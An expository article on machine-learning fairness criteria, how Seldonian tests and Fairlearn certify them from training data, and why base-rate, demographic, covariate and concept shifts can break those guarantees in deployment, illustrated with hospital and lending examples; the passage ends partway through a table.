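# Fairness constraints that fail when deployment data differ from training data

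## What a fairness constraint is and how a population can shift

A fairness constraint is a requirement developers set while building a predictive model that a specified difference between groups of people stay below a specified limit. Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts which patients have a disease, and its developers used records from 2019 to balance the model's errors across two demographic groups. In 2023, doctors are still using the model, but the disease has become much more common in one group and not in the other.

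Asiaee and Aryan (2026) open *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* with this hypothetical hospital and ask whether it should expect the balance to hold. The answer depends on which difference the developers limited and what changed about the patients, so both need definitions.

Hiding group membership from a model does not stop it from treating groups differently, because other features, such as a postcode, can reveal the group (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*). Developers therefore measure the model's outputs for each group. Some notions of fairness apply to individuals, chiefly the rule that similar people should get similar predictions, but most work on fairness under changing populations concerns groups.

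### One table, three criteria

In this example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients. In group A, 500 are ill, and in group B, 200 are. The confusion matrix for each group counts patients by whether they are ill and whether the model flagged them as ill. The percentages underneath are calculated from these counts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
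| Ill, not flagged (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Healthy but flagged (false positives) | 100 | 160 |
| Healthy, not flagged (true negatives) | 400 | 640 |
| Base rate: the ill among all patients | 50% | 20% |
| Selection rate: the flagged among all patients | 50% | 32% |
| True positive rate (TPR): the flagged among the ill | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR): the flagged among the healthy | 20% | 20% |
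| Positive predictive value (PPV): the ill among the flagged | 80% | 50% |

Write $Y=1$ for a patient who is ill, $\hat Y=1$ for one whom the model flags, and $G$ for the group.

*Demographic parity* requires the selection rate, $P(\hat Y=1 \mid G)$, to be the same for A and B. The rates in the table are 50% and 32%, so demographic parity fails. The fairness gap, the measured difference on the chosen criterion, is 18 percentage points. Some people prefer a ratio, and the legal literature has an "80% rule" under which the lower selection rate should be at least four fifths of the higher. Here the ratio is 32/50, or 64%, so the rates fail this test too.

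*Equalized odds*, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, requires true positive rates and false positive rates to be equal across groups, so $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=y, G)$ must be the same for every group, for both $y=1$ and $y=0$. The data in the table satisfy it exactly. *Equal opportunity* is a weaker criterion that requires only equal true positive rates.

*Predictive parity* requires that a flag be right equally often in each group, so $P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, G)$ must be the same for every group. This probability is 80% in group A and 50% in group B, so a doctor should trust a flag much less when the patient is from group B.

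Which of these criteria is fair is a moral question that arithmetic cannot settle. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could meet demographic parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each group. They also point out that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ (in the table, a model that flagged only the ill would select 50% of one group and 20% of the other). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, finds demographic parity hard to justify for predicting crime but well suited to hiring or university admissions, where the law may require equal proportions.

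Nor can the hospital simply ask for all of them. Chouldechova ties the quantities together in one identity, with $p$ for the base rate:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}$$

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model produces no false positives or no true positives. To raise group B's PPV to 80% while keeping its TPR at 80%, the model would need an FPR of 5% in that group, compared with 20% in group A. Demographic parity and equalized odds also conflict when base rates differ. A group's selection rate is the average of its TPR and FPR, weighted by its shares of ill and healthy people. Two groups with equal error rates but different base rates therefore have equal selection rates only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the flag gives no information about who is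 ill.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no flags. They considered three conditions. A score of 30% should mean a 30% chance of illness in each group, the average score among the ill should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score among the healthy. All three can hold together only when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. They also show that the conditions can hold approximately only when the data are close to one of those two cases.

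ProPublica journalists examined COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova then showed that a score with predictive parity must have unequal error rates when base rates differ as much as they did in the data from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. She remarks that the base rate is a constraint that the score's designers cannot directly control.

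### Where developers impose the constraint

Developers can act on the data before training, on the training itself, or on the finished model's output.

Acting on the data usually means reweighting it, so that some examples count as more than one person and others as less. With the patients above, developers could count each ill patient in group B 1.75 times and each healthy one about 0.81 times. In group A, the weights would be 0.7 for ill patients and 1.3 for healthy ones. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 35%, and a model trained on the weighted data is less likely to associate group B with health. This moves the groups' selection rates closer together but doesn't guarantee that the gap will fall below any particular size.

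A constraint inside the training objective is more direct. Training ordinarily searches for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss $\ell$, a penalty for wrong predictions, as small as possible. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) gives the constrained version in a general form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X),Y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[g(f_\theta(X),G)\big]\le \varepsilon$$

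Here $X$ stands for a person's features, $f_\theta$ for the model, $g$ for the measure of unfairness (which must also involve $Y$ for equalized odds) and $\varepsilon$ for the limit, say 0.05 for five percentage points. A smaller $\varepsilon$ generally lowers accuracy. Solving this problem directly can be awkward. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) describes a well-known method by Agarwal and colleagues that turns it into a sequence of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes are weighted more heavily than others. The result is a randomized classifier with the lowest training error that the constraint allows.

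Developers can impose a fairness constraint after training by adjusting the model's output. If the model produces a score, they can choose a separate cutoff for each group. Hardt and colleagues show how to find the cutoffs that give equalized odds with the smallest loss of accuracy. These cutoffs sometimes have to be random, so two people in the same group with the same score may get different answers. Equal opportunity never requires random cutoffs. If the model gives only a yes-or-no prediction, developers can reach equalized odds by overriding some predictions at random. With two groups, this takes four probabilities (how often to output "yes" after an original yes or no, in each group), and a small linear program finds the best ones. The method takes little computation and works without access to the model's internals, but whoever uses the model has to know each person's group when making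 a prediction.

All of these methods base their calculations on the training distribution, the population from which the training data came. The expectations in the formula above are averages over that population, and Hardt's cutoffs come from the joint distribution of score, group and outcome within it. Developers have only a sample of this population, though, and a high-confidence guarantee is a proof that covers the inference from the sample to the training distribution. None of the calculations include the deployment distribution, the population on which the model will be used.

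### How the population can change

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift, or distribution shift, as any difference between the joint distributions of the training and deployment data, $P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)\neq P_{\text{deploy}}(X,Y)$. This definition is too broad to reason with. More useful definitions factor the joint distribution into either $P(Y\mid X)\,P(X)$ or $P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$ and let one factor change while the other stays fixed. Adding the group $G$ to these definitions gives the list of shifts that matter for fairness.

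| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y\mid X)$ | A clinic's patients are older than they used to be, but the risk at each age is the same. |
| Base-rate shift | $P(Y\mid G)$ | $P(X\mid Y,G)$ | In winter more people have flu, and those who have it cough as they did in summer. |
| Demographic shift | $P(G)$ | $P(X,Y\mid G)$ | A bank opens a branch in a university town; its young customers there behave like its young customers elsewhere, but there are more of them. |
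| Concept shift | $P(Y\mid X)$ | $P(X)$ | Interest rates rise, and borrowers with the same income and debts default more often. |
| Compound shift | Several of these at once | Possibly nothing | A hospital buys a new scanner, which produces different images and attracts different patients. |

Covariate shift and base-rate shift are easy to confuse because both change the features the model receives. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the same model flags 5% of patients. The increase could be due to covariate shift, where the mix of X-rays has changed but each kind of X-ray is as likely to indicate pneumonia as before, or to base-rate shift, where an epidemic has made pneumonia more common.

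Base-rate shift changes $P(Y\mid X)$ but leaves $P(X\mid Y)$ fixed. For example, suppose 90% of people with pneumonia cough, and 10% of people without it do. At a base rate of 1%, a cough means about an 8% chance of pneumonia; at a base rate of 10%, it means a 50% chance. Anyone who looked only at $P(Y\mid X)$ would call this concept shift. Causation is a fair guide to which assumption is plausible. Diseases cause symptoms, so in diagnosis one expects $P(X\mid Y)$ to be stable. In card fraud, the example Moreno-Torres and colleagues use, the cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so $P(Y\mid X)$ is more likely to be stable. Lipton and colleagues define base-rate shift for the population as a whole. Asiaee and Aryan study the version in the table, where each group's base rate can change by its own amount.

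Demographic shift is hard to recognize from aggregate figures. In the patients above, the overall base rate is 35%. If group B grew to three quarters of the population, that rate would drop to 27.5%, even though nothing within either group had changed. The groups whose shares change may also differ from the groups in the constraint. For example, a model may have to treat men and women alike while the age mix of its users changes. Taturyan and colleagues call changes in group composition the primary driver of deployment bias in practice. That seems too strong as a general rule, because other things often change at the same time.

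In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside the case where both factors change, because they considered it rarer than the others and impossible to solve. It may be hard, but it doesn't look rare, at least in medicine. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, tested a model for recognising skin conditions on data from a new country. They found differences in the patients' ages, in how common some conditions were at a given age and sex, and in the images themselves.

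The literature uses these names inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift and found some in which $P(Y\mid X)$ must stay the same and one in which it must change. Schrouff and colleagues use the term for any change in the distribution of the features given their causes, and write "exclusive covariate shift" for the narrower sense in the table. When a method is said to "handle covariate shift", readers therefore need to check which probabilities are assumed to change and which to stay the same.

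### A gap belongs to a model and a population

The table of patients can also serve as the second half of a before-and-after picture. Suppose that in an earlier year half of each group was ill, and that the model flagged 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy, as it does now. Group B then had the same counts as group A, and all three criteria held. Since then illness in group B has fallen to 20%, while ill and healthy patients have kept the same features as before. The result is the table: a gap of 18 points in selection rates and 30 points in how often a flag is right, with equalized odds intact. Nobody touched the model. (Asiaee and Aryan prove that this is the general pattern for base-rate shift, which answers the question about their hospital.)

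Hardt and colleagues call criteria of this type "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of prediction, group and outcome. For yes-or-no predictions and two groups, that means the eight counts at the top of the table. The model determines how a patient with given features is classified, and the population determines how many such patients there are, which group they belong to and whether they are ill. The claim that a model is fair is therefore about both the model and the population, and it can become false when either changes.

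This failure also occurs with real data. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) applied an income classifier trained on 2014 data from US states to data from 2018 and showed that its violation of demographic parity could grow. In the skin-condition study by Schrouff and colleagues, the same model's largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on data from the source population and 12.86 on data from the new one.

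## How a fairness guarantee is certified from training data

If a model's selection rates differ by 3 points on the records of 500 patients, the gap in the population those patients came from could easily be 1 point or 6. So a model that meets a fairness constraint on a sample may violate it in the population, even if the population never changes. Some algorithms address this by releasing a model only if it passes a statistical test on data not used to choose it. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

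### The test, step by step

The user supplies a function $g$ that is positive when a model $\theta$ is unfair, and a tolerated probability of failure $\delta$. Suppose the hospital wants the model to flag at most 20% of the healthy patients in group B. Then $g(\theta)=\mathrm{FPR}_B(\theta)-0.20$. (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, use a limit of this kind as their illustration, because it is simpler than a gap between two groups.) The user doesn't need to know the value of $g$ for any particular model. If $D$ is the training data and $a(D)$ is the model that algorithm $a$ produces from it, the algorithm has to satisfy

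$$\Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The regression and classification algorithms of Thomas and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Split the data into two parts. The regression version puts 20% in the first part and 80% in the second.
2. Use the first part to choose one candidate model, which should be accurate and also likely to pass the coming test.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on $g$ for that candidate.
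4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The guarantee comes entirely from the test on the second part of the training data. A badly chosen candidate doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it will usually fail that test.

The split matters because a search over many models tends to find one whose errors look balanced by chance on the records it searched. If the algorithm instead checked every model against the same data and kept the best one that passed, the probability of ending up with an unfair model could be as high as $\delta$ times the number of models. With $\delta=0.05$ and twenty models, that upper limit is 1, so the guarantee is worthless.

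"No Solution Found" can mean that there were too few data or that the user asked for something impossible. For example, a user might require two groups to have nearly equal average predictions and nearly equal average prediction errors. If the groups' true averages differ substantially, no model can meet both requirements, and the algorithm should return "No Solution Found" with high probability. That result is reasonable when the hospital can keep using its existing procedure. Thomas and colleagues concede that the approach may not be viable when a new decision rule is required.

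### How much data a pass requires

Hoeffding's inequality gives one way to compute the bound. Take $m$ independent observations whose possible values span a range $b$, with observed average $\bar Z$ and true average $\mu$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mu\ \le\ \bar Z+b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

Here each observation is a healthy patient in group B, counted as 1 if the model flags them and 0 if it doesn't. The range $b$ is therefore 1, and $\mu$ is the group's FPR. Suppose the candidate flags 17% of these patients and $\delta=0.05$.

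| Healthy group-B patients in the test | Margin | Upper bound on FPR | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.209 | No Solution Found |
| 2,000 | 0.027 | 0.197 | Model returned |

The observed rate is the same in both rows. To pass at that rate, the test needs at least 1,665 healthy patients. Since a fifth of group B is ill and a fifth of the data is used to choose the candidate, the hospital would need records for about 2,600 group-B patients in total.

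Certifying a limit on the difference between groups takes more data. Thomas and colleagues pair each person from one group with a person from the other and apply the inequality to the differences. The difference between two flags can be −1, 0 or 1, so the range is twice that of a single flag. The method also has to bound the gap in both directions, using $\delta/2$ for each. If the observed FPR gap were 0.02 and the limit 0.05, the distance to the limit would again be 0.03, but the test would need about 8,200 healthy patients from each group.

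Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it holds for every distribution with the given range. Student's t-test gives a tighter bound but relies on the sample average being roughly normally distributed. In the hospital example, the t-test would pass the model with about 430 healthy patients. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. On synthetic data about job applicants, their Hoeffding version needed around 300,000 records to return a model more than half the time, while the t-test version needed around 10,000 and kept its failure rate below 5%.

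One experiment used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Ordinary linear regression overpredicted men's grades relative to women's by 0.28 grade points. The t-test version of the Seldonian algorithm, with a limit of 0.05, kept the difference to 0.03. A second experiment predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, and only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five fairness definitions tested. The students used for training and evaluation came from the same pool, so these results support the guarantee only for an unchanged population.

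### What the 95% refers to

The probability $1-\delta$ is over random draws of the training data. If 1,000 hospitals each drew their own random sample from the same population and ran the same algorithm with $\delta=0.05$, on average at most 50 of them would get an unfair model. The 95% is not the share of patients who are treated fairly. It is also not the probability that a particular model is fair, because that model's FPR in the population is either above 20% or it isn't.

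A run that returns "No Solution Found" also counts as fair. The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unfair model across all its runs, so the share of unfair models among those it returns can be much higher. Suppose the search at every hospital produced a candidate with a true FPR of 21%. About 50 candidates might pass by luck, and the other 950 hospitals would get no model. The guarantee would still hold, although every model in use would be unfair.

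Thomas and colleagues point out that over $k$ runs, the probability of returning at least one unfair model can reach $k\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, that is up to 25% for a hospital that retrains once a year for five years. Using several constraints also raises the risk. If the limits on TPR and FPR each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails can reach 10%.

### What Fairlearn's guarantee covers

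The Python package Fairlearn implements the method that Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues introduced in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018). The method solves a sequence of weighted classification problems, with the weights in each round depending on the fairness gaps left by earlier rounds. If group A's selection rate is too high under demographic parity, the next round raises the penalty for positive predictions in group A and lowers it in group B. The underlying learning algorithm doesn't have to account for the constraint. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which documents bias mitigation methods, it needs only the usual functions for fitting and predicting.

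Agarwal and colleagues prove that a model that meets the constraint on the training sample comes close to meeting it on the distribution behind that sample. For exact demographic parity and most common families of classifiers, the result is

$$\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid G=a)-P(\hat Y=1)\big|\ \le\ \tilde O\big(n_a^{-1/2}\big),$$

where $n_a$ is the number of training examples from group $a$ and $\tilde O$ hides constants and the dependence on $\delta$. With four times as many examples from the group, the bound on the remaining gap roughly halves. For equalized odds, the relevant number is the count of people in the group with a given outcome, so a small group with few ill patients gets a weak bound.

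This proof needs no held-out data because it covers every classifier in the family at once, but this makes the hidden constants depend on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random noise. A held-out test avoids this dependence because it checks only one classifier, chosen beforehand.

The two methods also treat sampling error in opposite ways. Agarwal and colleagues loosen the constraint during training to allow for it, while a Seldonian test adds a margin of safety. With a limit of 0.20 and an allowance of 0.03, a model with an observed FPR of 0.23 would meet the loosened constraint, but any model above 0.17 would fail the Seldonian test. Fairlearn's method also has no final test that could cause it to withhold a model.

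The literature is inconsistent about whether Fairlearn provides high-confidence fairness guarantees. Giguere and colleagues list it with the Seldonian algorithms as doing so. Thomas and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, say that Fairlearn bounds how unfair a model may be but doesn't use that bound to limit the probability of producing an unfair one. Their description is more useful to someone who has to meet a fixed limit. They also suggest that a Seldonian algorithm could use Fairlearn's bounds to reject models, which would remove much of the difference between the two approaches.

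Fairlearn's method uses all the data for training and always gives an answer, but it cannot express predictive parity because that criterion conditions on the model's own predictions. A Seldonian test can handle predictive parity.

### The step that needs an unchanged population

In the hospital example, Hoeffding's inequality applies because the healthy group-B patients in the test are independent draws from the training distribution and the algorithm chose the candidate without using their data. The average $\mu$ is therefore the candidate's FPR in the training distribution. If the upper bound is 0.197, the hospital can conclude that $\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{train}}$ is below 0.20, subject to the 5% risk.

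The hospital wants to know $\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{deploy}}$, the rate among the patients it will see next year. The final step sets $\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{deploy}}=\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{train}}$, which the training data cannot justify. The equality holds if healthy patients in group B have the same distribution of features in both populations. Thomas and colleagues build this condition into their general formulation by assuming that the training data and the data on which the constraint must hold are independent and identically distributed. They list guarantees under covariate shift as an open question.

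Collecting more training data doesn't help with this step. With a million healthy patients, the margin would shrink to about 0.001 and the bound would be 0.171, but the bound would still apply only to the old population.

Giguere and colleagues make the distinction explicit. Let $g$ measure unfairness on the training distribution and $g'$ measure the same thing on the deployment distribution. An algorithm can then have either of two properties:

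$$\text{Property A:}\quad \Pr\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$
$$\text{Property B:}\quad \Pr\big(g'(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The training data $D$ and the model $a(D)$ are the same in both lines. Only the population used to judge the model differs.

A change in patients' ages alone can make the FPR in deployment differ from the FPR in training. Suppose the model flags 10% of healthy group-B patients under 60 and 30% of those over 60. In the training distribution, 65% of these healthy patients are under 60, so the FPR is $0.65\times 0.10+0.35\times 0.30=0.17$. After a demographic shift, only 40% are under 60, and the FPR becomes $0.40\times 0.10+0.60\times 0.30=0.22$. The model still flags the same share of healthy patients in each age group, but its overall FPR now exceeds the limit.

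The shift can raise the probability of failure from 5% to almost 100%. If the hospital has plenty of data, almost every training sample will lead to a model much like this one, with an FPR near 0.17 in training and near 0.22 in deployment. Property A then holds with probability close to 1, even though $g'$ is positive almost every time. The user's choice of $\delta$ does not limit how often this happens, because $\delta$ accounts only for unlucky samples from the training distribution.

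A shift can also lower the FPR. If the share of healthy patients under 60 rose to 80%, the FPR would fall to 0.14. Property A doesn't determine the rate in deployment. To obtain Property B, an algorithm needs further information about the deployment distribution, such as the range of possible age mixes that Giguere and colleagues' algorithm, Shifty, takes as input.

### Unfairness that appears without any shift

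A model that looked fair in development can turn out to be unfair in use even if the population has not changed, because the original result may have been luck. In *D-Hacking* (2024), Black, Gillis and Hall used Fairlearn to train four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, aiming to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. They repeated this over ten random splits into training and test data. The figures below are gaps on the test data, in percentage points.

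| Model | Average over ten splits | Split where logistic regression did best |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.61 | 12.79 |
| Logistic regression | 20.08 | 6.74 |
| Random forest | 9.47 | 10.92 |
| Support vector machine | 9.01 | 8.40 |

On average, logistic regression was the least fair of the four models by a factor of about two, but on one split it looked the fairest. A similar reversal occurred on German credit data, where its gap averaged 9.22 points but was 0.80 on its best split. Every split came from the same pool of people, so distribution shift cannot explain these differences.

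Black and colleagues call selecting a model because of such a result "d-hacking", by analogy with p-hacking, where researchers rerun an analysis until it gives a significant result. A developer can do this deliberately or by accident. The confidence margin in a Seldonian test protects against a single lucky sample, but if a developer runs the test on ten splits with $\delta=0.05$ and reports only a pass, the failure probability could be as high as 50%. Setting $\delta=0.005$ for each test would bring that limit back to 5%, but would require more data.

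Larger samples reduce sampling instability, and repeated random splits reveal it. Neither helps with distribution shift, because the larger samples and the training and test data in every split still come from the original population, not the deployment population.

The two problems can be hard to tell apart in a single experiment. Black and colleagues also trained models in one area of Boston and tested them in another, and the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.69 to 30.63 points. A rise this large suggests a real difference between the areas. But the same type of model had averaged 20 points in the experiment without a shift, so the 8.69 may have been low by chance, and some of the rise may be sampling noise.

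## Which fairness criteria break under which shift

A fairness criterion still holds after a shift if the rates it compares stay the same in every group: selection rates for demographic parity, TPR and FPR for equalized odds, and PPV for predictive parity. The fairness gap in deployment then equals the gap in training, and the last step of the hospital's argument is sound. The model stays the same in all the examples.

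### Base-rate shift

Under base-rate shift, group B has more or fewer ill patients than before, but the mix of features among ill patients stays the same, as does the mix among healthy patients. The model uses only a patient's features and perhaps their group, so it flags the same share of ill patients and the same share of healthy patients as before. Every group therefore keeps its TPR and FPR, whatever the model and its cutoffs. Asiaee and Aryan use this argument to prove that equalized odds still holds. Approximate guarantees hold too, so a TPR gap of 4 points in training is still 4 points in deployment, and group B's FPR stays within the hospital's certified limit of 20%.

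The selection rate does depend on the base rate $p$:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G)=p\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}=\mathrm{FPR}+p\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$$

The selection rate is a straight line in the base rate $p$, with slope $\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$. A model that separates ill from healthy patients well has a steep slope, so its selection rates change more with the base rate than a poor model's do. For a perfect model the slope is 1, so the selection rate rises by one percentage point for each percentage point added to the base rate.

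Predictive parity depends on the base rate through Bayes' rule:

$$\mathrm{PPV}=\frac{p\,\mathrm{TPR}}{p\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose two groups start with the same base rate and the same error rates, so all three criteria hold. Then the disease becomes more common in group B.

| | Group A | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 80% |
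| FPR | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| PPV | 63% | 63% | 80% |

Demographic parity is now off by 12 points and predictive parity by 17, while equalized odds still holds exactly.

PPV is most sensitive to the base rate when the base rate is low. With these error rates, raising the base rate from 1% to 11% increases PPV from 4% to 33%, while raising it from 50% to 60% increases PPV only from 80% to 86%. Predictive parity is therefore most fragile when the outcome is rare, as it is in much disease screening.

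Asiaee and Aryan call equalized odds an attractive choice where base rates are likely to shift. Their argument is about how long the constraint will last, and doesn't settle whether it is the right one.

### Can parity hold at two sets of base rates?

The example might seem to depend on convenient numbers. Asiaee and Aryan prove that it doesn't, with a short calculation. Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the old base rates and $p'_A$ and $p'_B$ for the new ones. If demographic parity holds at both times, the two groups' selection rates are equal before and equal after, so they must have changed by the same amount. Each selection rate changes by its slope times the change in the base rate, which gives

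$$(p'_A-p_A)(\mathrm{TPR}_A-\mathrm{FPR}_A)=(p'_B-p_B)(\mathrm{TPR}_B-\mathrm{FPR}_B).$$

For a model that is informative in both groups, this becomes the condition in their theorem:

$$\frac{p'_A-p_A}{p'_B-p_B}=\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_B-\mathrm{FPR}_B}{\mathrm{TPR}_A-\mathrm{FPR}_A}$$

On a graph with the two base rates as axes, the combinations that satisfy demographic parity form a single straight line. If the slopes are equal, as in the example, the base rates have to rise or fall by the same number of points. If the model's slope were 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B, group B's base rate would have to rise by 20 points for every 10 points in group A. Nothing about an epidemic or a recession makes its effects follow such a ratio. The only other way to keep parity, according to the theorem, is for the model to be useless in both groups, with TPR equal to FPR. (Their proof skips a model that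 is useless in only one group. The first equation covers it: that group's base rate can change freely, but the other group's has to stay put.)

The theorem concerns exact parity, but real constraints usually allow some gap. If the limit is five points and the slopes are 0.6, a model that starts at exact parity stays within the limit as long as the base rates drift apart by no more than 8.3 points. If the groups' trends differ only slightly, the constraint may therefore hold for some years.

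For predictive parity, Asiaee and Aryan say only that the shift must satisfy a nonlinear constraint. The constraint is simple when written in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged person is ill equal the group's odds of illness times TPR/FPR. Base-rate shift doesn't change TPR/FPR, so predictive parity survives only if the odds of illness change by the same factor in both groups.

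For example, suppose two groups have illness base rates of 50% and 20%, a TPR of 80% in both, and FPRs of 20% and 5%. A flag is then right 80% of the time in each group, which means the PPVs are equal. If the odds of illness double in both groups, the base rates become 67% and 33%, and the PPV rises to 89% in each, so predictive parity still holds. But demographic parity is preserved under different conditions from predictive parity, so a shift that preserves one will usually break the other.

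Asiaee and Aryan checked these formulas on synthetic data. They drew two features for each person from normal distributions whose centres depended on the person's group and outcome. They set the groups' base rates to 0.3 and 0.5 in the training data and varied the deployment base rates from 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.1. The equalized-odds gap (here, the TPR gap plus the FPR gap) stayed near 0.03. The demographic parity gap was near zero when the base rates matched and rose to over 0.2 at the largest shift. Gaps predicted from the training data's TPR and FPR were close to the measured gaps. The paper's algorithm for resetting cutoffs after a base-rate shift uses the same formulas.

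An earlier paper, *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022), proved that equalized odds still holds under such a shift and tested this on computer-generated images. The task was to tell cubes from cylinders, with red and yellow objects as the two groups. In the training images, 80% of red objects and 20% of yellow ones were cylinders, and in the deployment images these figures were reversed. A model that was fair on the training images was also fair on the deployment images. Both experiments used data built so that the distribution of features for a given outcome and group did not change, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show whether real populations shift in this way.

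### Demographic shift

If only group B's share of the population changes, all three criteria still hold. They compare probabilities calculated within each group, which don't depend on the group's size.

A change in group sizes alone can violate a fairness limit if developers measure each group's gap from the population average, as the theorem behind Fairlearn does. Suppose the selection rates are 50% in group A and 44% in group B. When the groups are the same size, the average is 47% and each group is 3 points away from it. If group B shrinks to a tenth of the population, the average rises to 49.4% and group B is 5.4 points away. The model would now violate a five-point limit, even though neither group's selection rate has changed and the difference between them is still 6 points.

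A change in some other attribute, such as age, is more serious. In the earlier example, ageing alone raised group B's FPR from 17% to 22%. If group A started with the same age mix and the same error rates at each age but didn't get older, equalized odds would fail, even though the FPR at each age would still be the same in both groups.

If both groups in this example had aged in the same way, their FPRs would have stayed equal, both rising to 22%. But if the model had flagged 17% of healthy group-A patients at every age, the FPRs would have started equal at 17%, and the same ageing in both groups would have left group A at 17% and group B at 22%.

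*Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* gives a condition that rules out both failures. If a model satisfies equalized odds separately at every value of the other attribute, it will still satisfy equalized odds after that attribute's distribution changes. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of group and outcome. Age rarely is, because older patients are more often ill and one group may be older than another. Without that independence, equal error rates across groups at every age don't guarantee equal error rates overall.

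Selection rates and PPVs are also averages over patients of different ages, so demographic parity and predictive parity can fail for the same reason.

### Covariate shift

Covariate shift changes only the mix of features. *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020) mentions loan applicants, whose characteristics change with the economy and with who decides to apply.

Equalized odds can fail here even if the base rate doesn't move. Suppose some patients have typical symptoms and others have unusual ones, and that half of each type are ill. The model catches 90% of the ill patients with typical symptoms but only 40% of those with unusual symptoms. It flags 20% of healthy patients of either type. At first 80% of patients in both groups have typical symptoms, so the TPR is

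$$0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.4=0.80.$$

Later, half of group B's patients have unusual symptoms, and its TPR is

$$0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.4=0.65.$$

| | Group A | Group B, after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 80% | 65% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 42.5% |
| PPV | 80% | 76% |

The shift breaks all three criteria. Equalized odds fails because the model detects 90% of illness in one type of patient and only 40% in the other. If the two rates were equal, the mix of patients wouldn't matter. Most models are less accurate on some cases than others, though, and a developer who has balanced the average TPR may never have checked how it varies within a group.

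In this example only one group's features changed. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2023) calls this asymmetric covariate shift and links it to poor representation in the training data. If those data cover the full range of one group but only part of the range of the other, most people in deployment who are unlike those in the training data will come from the second group. Asymmetric shift is a particular concern for minorities because developers tend to have less data about them.

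How much covariate shift can change demographic parity depends on each group's starting selection rate. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* shows that a group is potentially most sensitive to covariate shift when the model selects about half of its members. If the model selects only 2% of a group, a moderate shift can't lower that rate by much because so few members are selected to begin with. At 50%, a moderate shift can move the rate substantially in either direction.

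### Concept shift

If the relationship between features and outcomes changes but the features within each group stay the same, the model's predictions also stay the same. Selection rates therefore don't change, and demographic parity still holds. Equalized odds and predictive parity can fail because they also depend on the true outcomes, which have changed.

A hypothetical lender uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay. In each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, the model predicts that 500 will repay, and 400 of them would. Of the 500 it predicts will default, 100 would repay. Interest rates then rise, and one group has more variable-rate loans. In that group, 100 of the 400 applicants correctly predicted to repay now default.

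| | Before, both groups | After, variable-rate group |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 80% | 75% |
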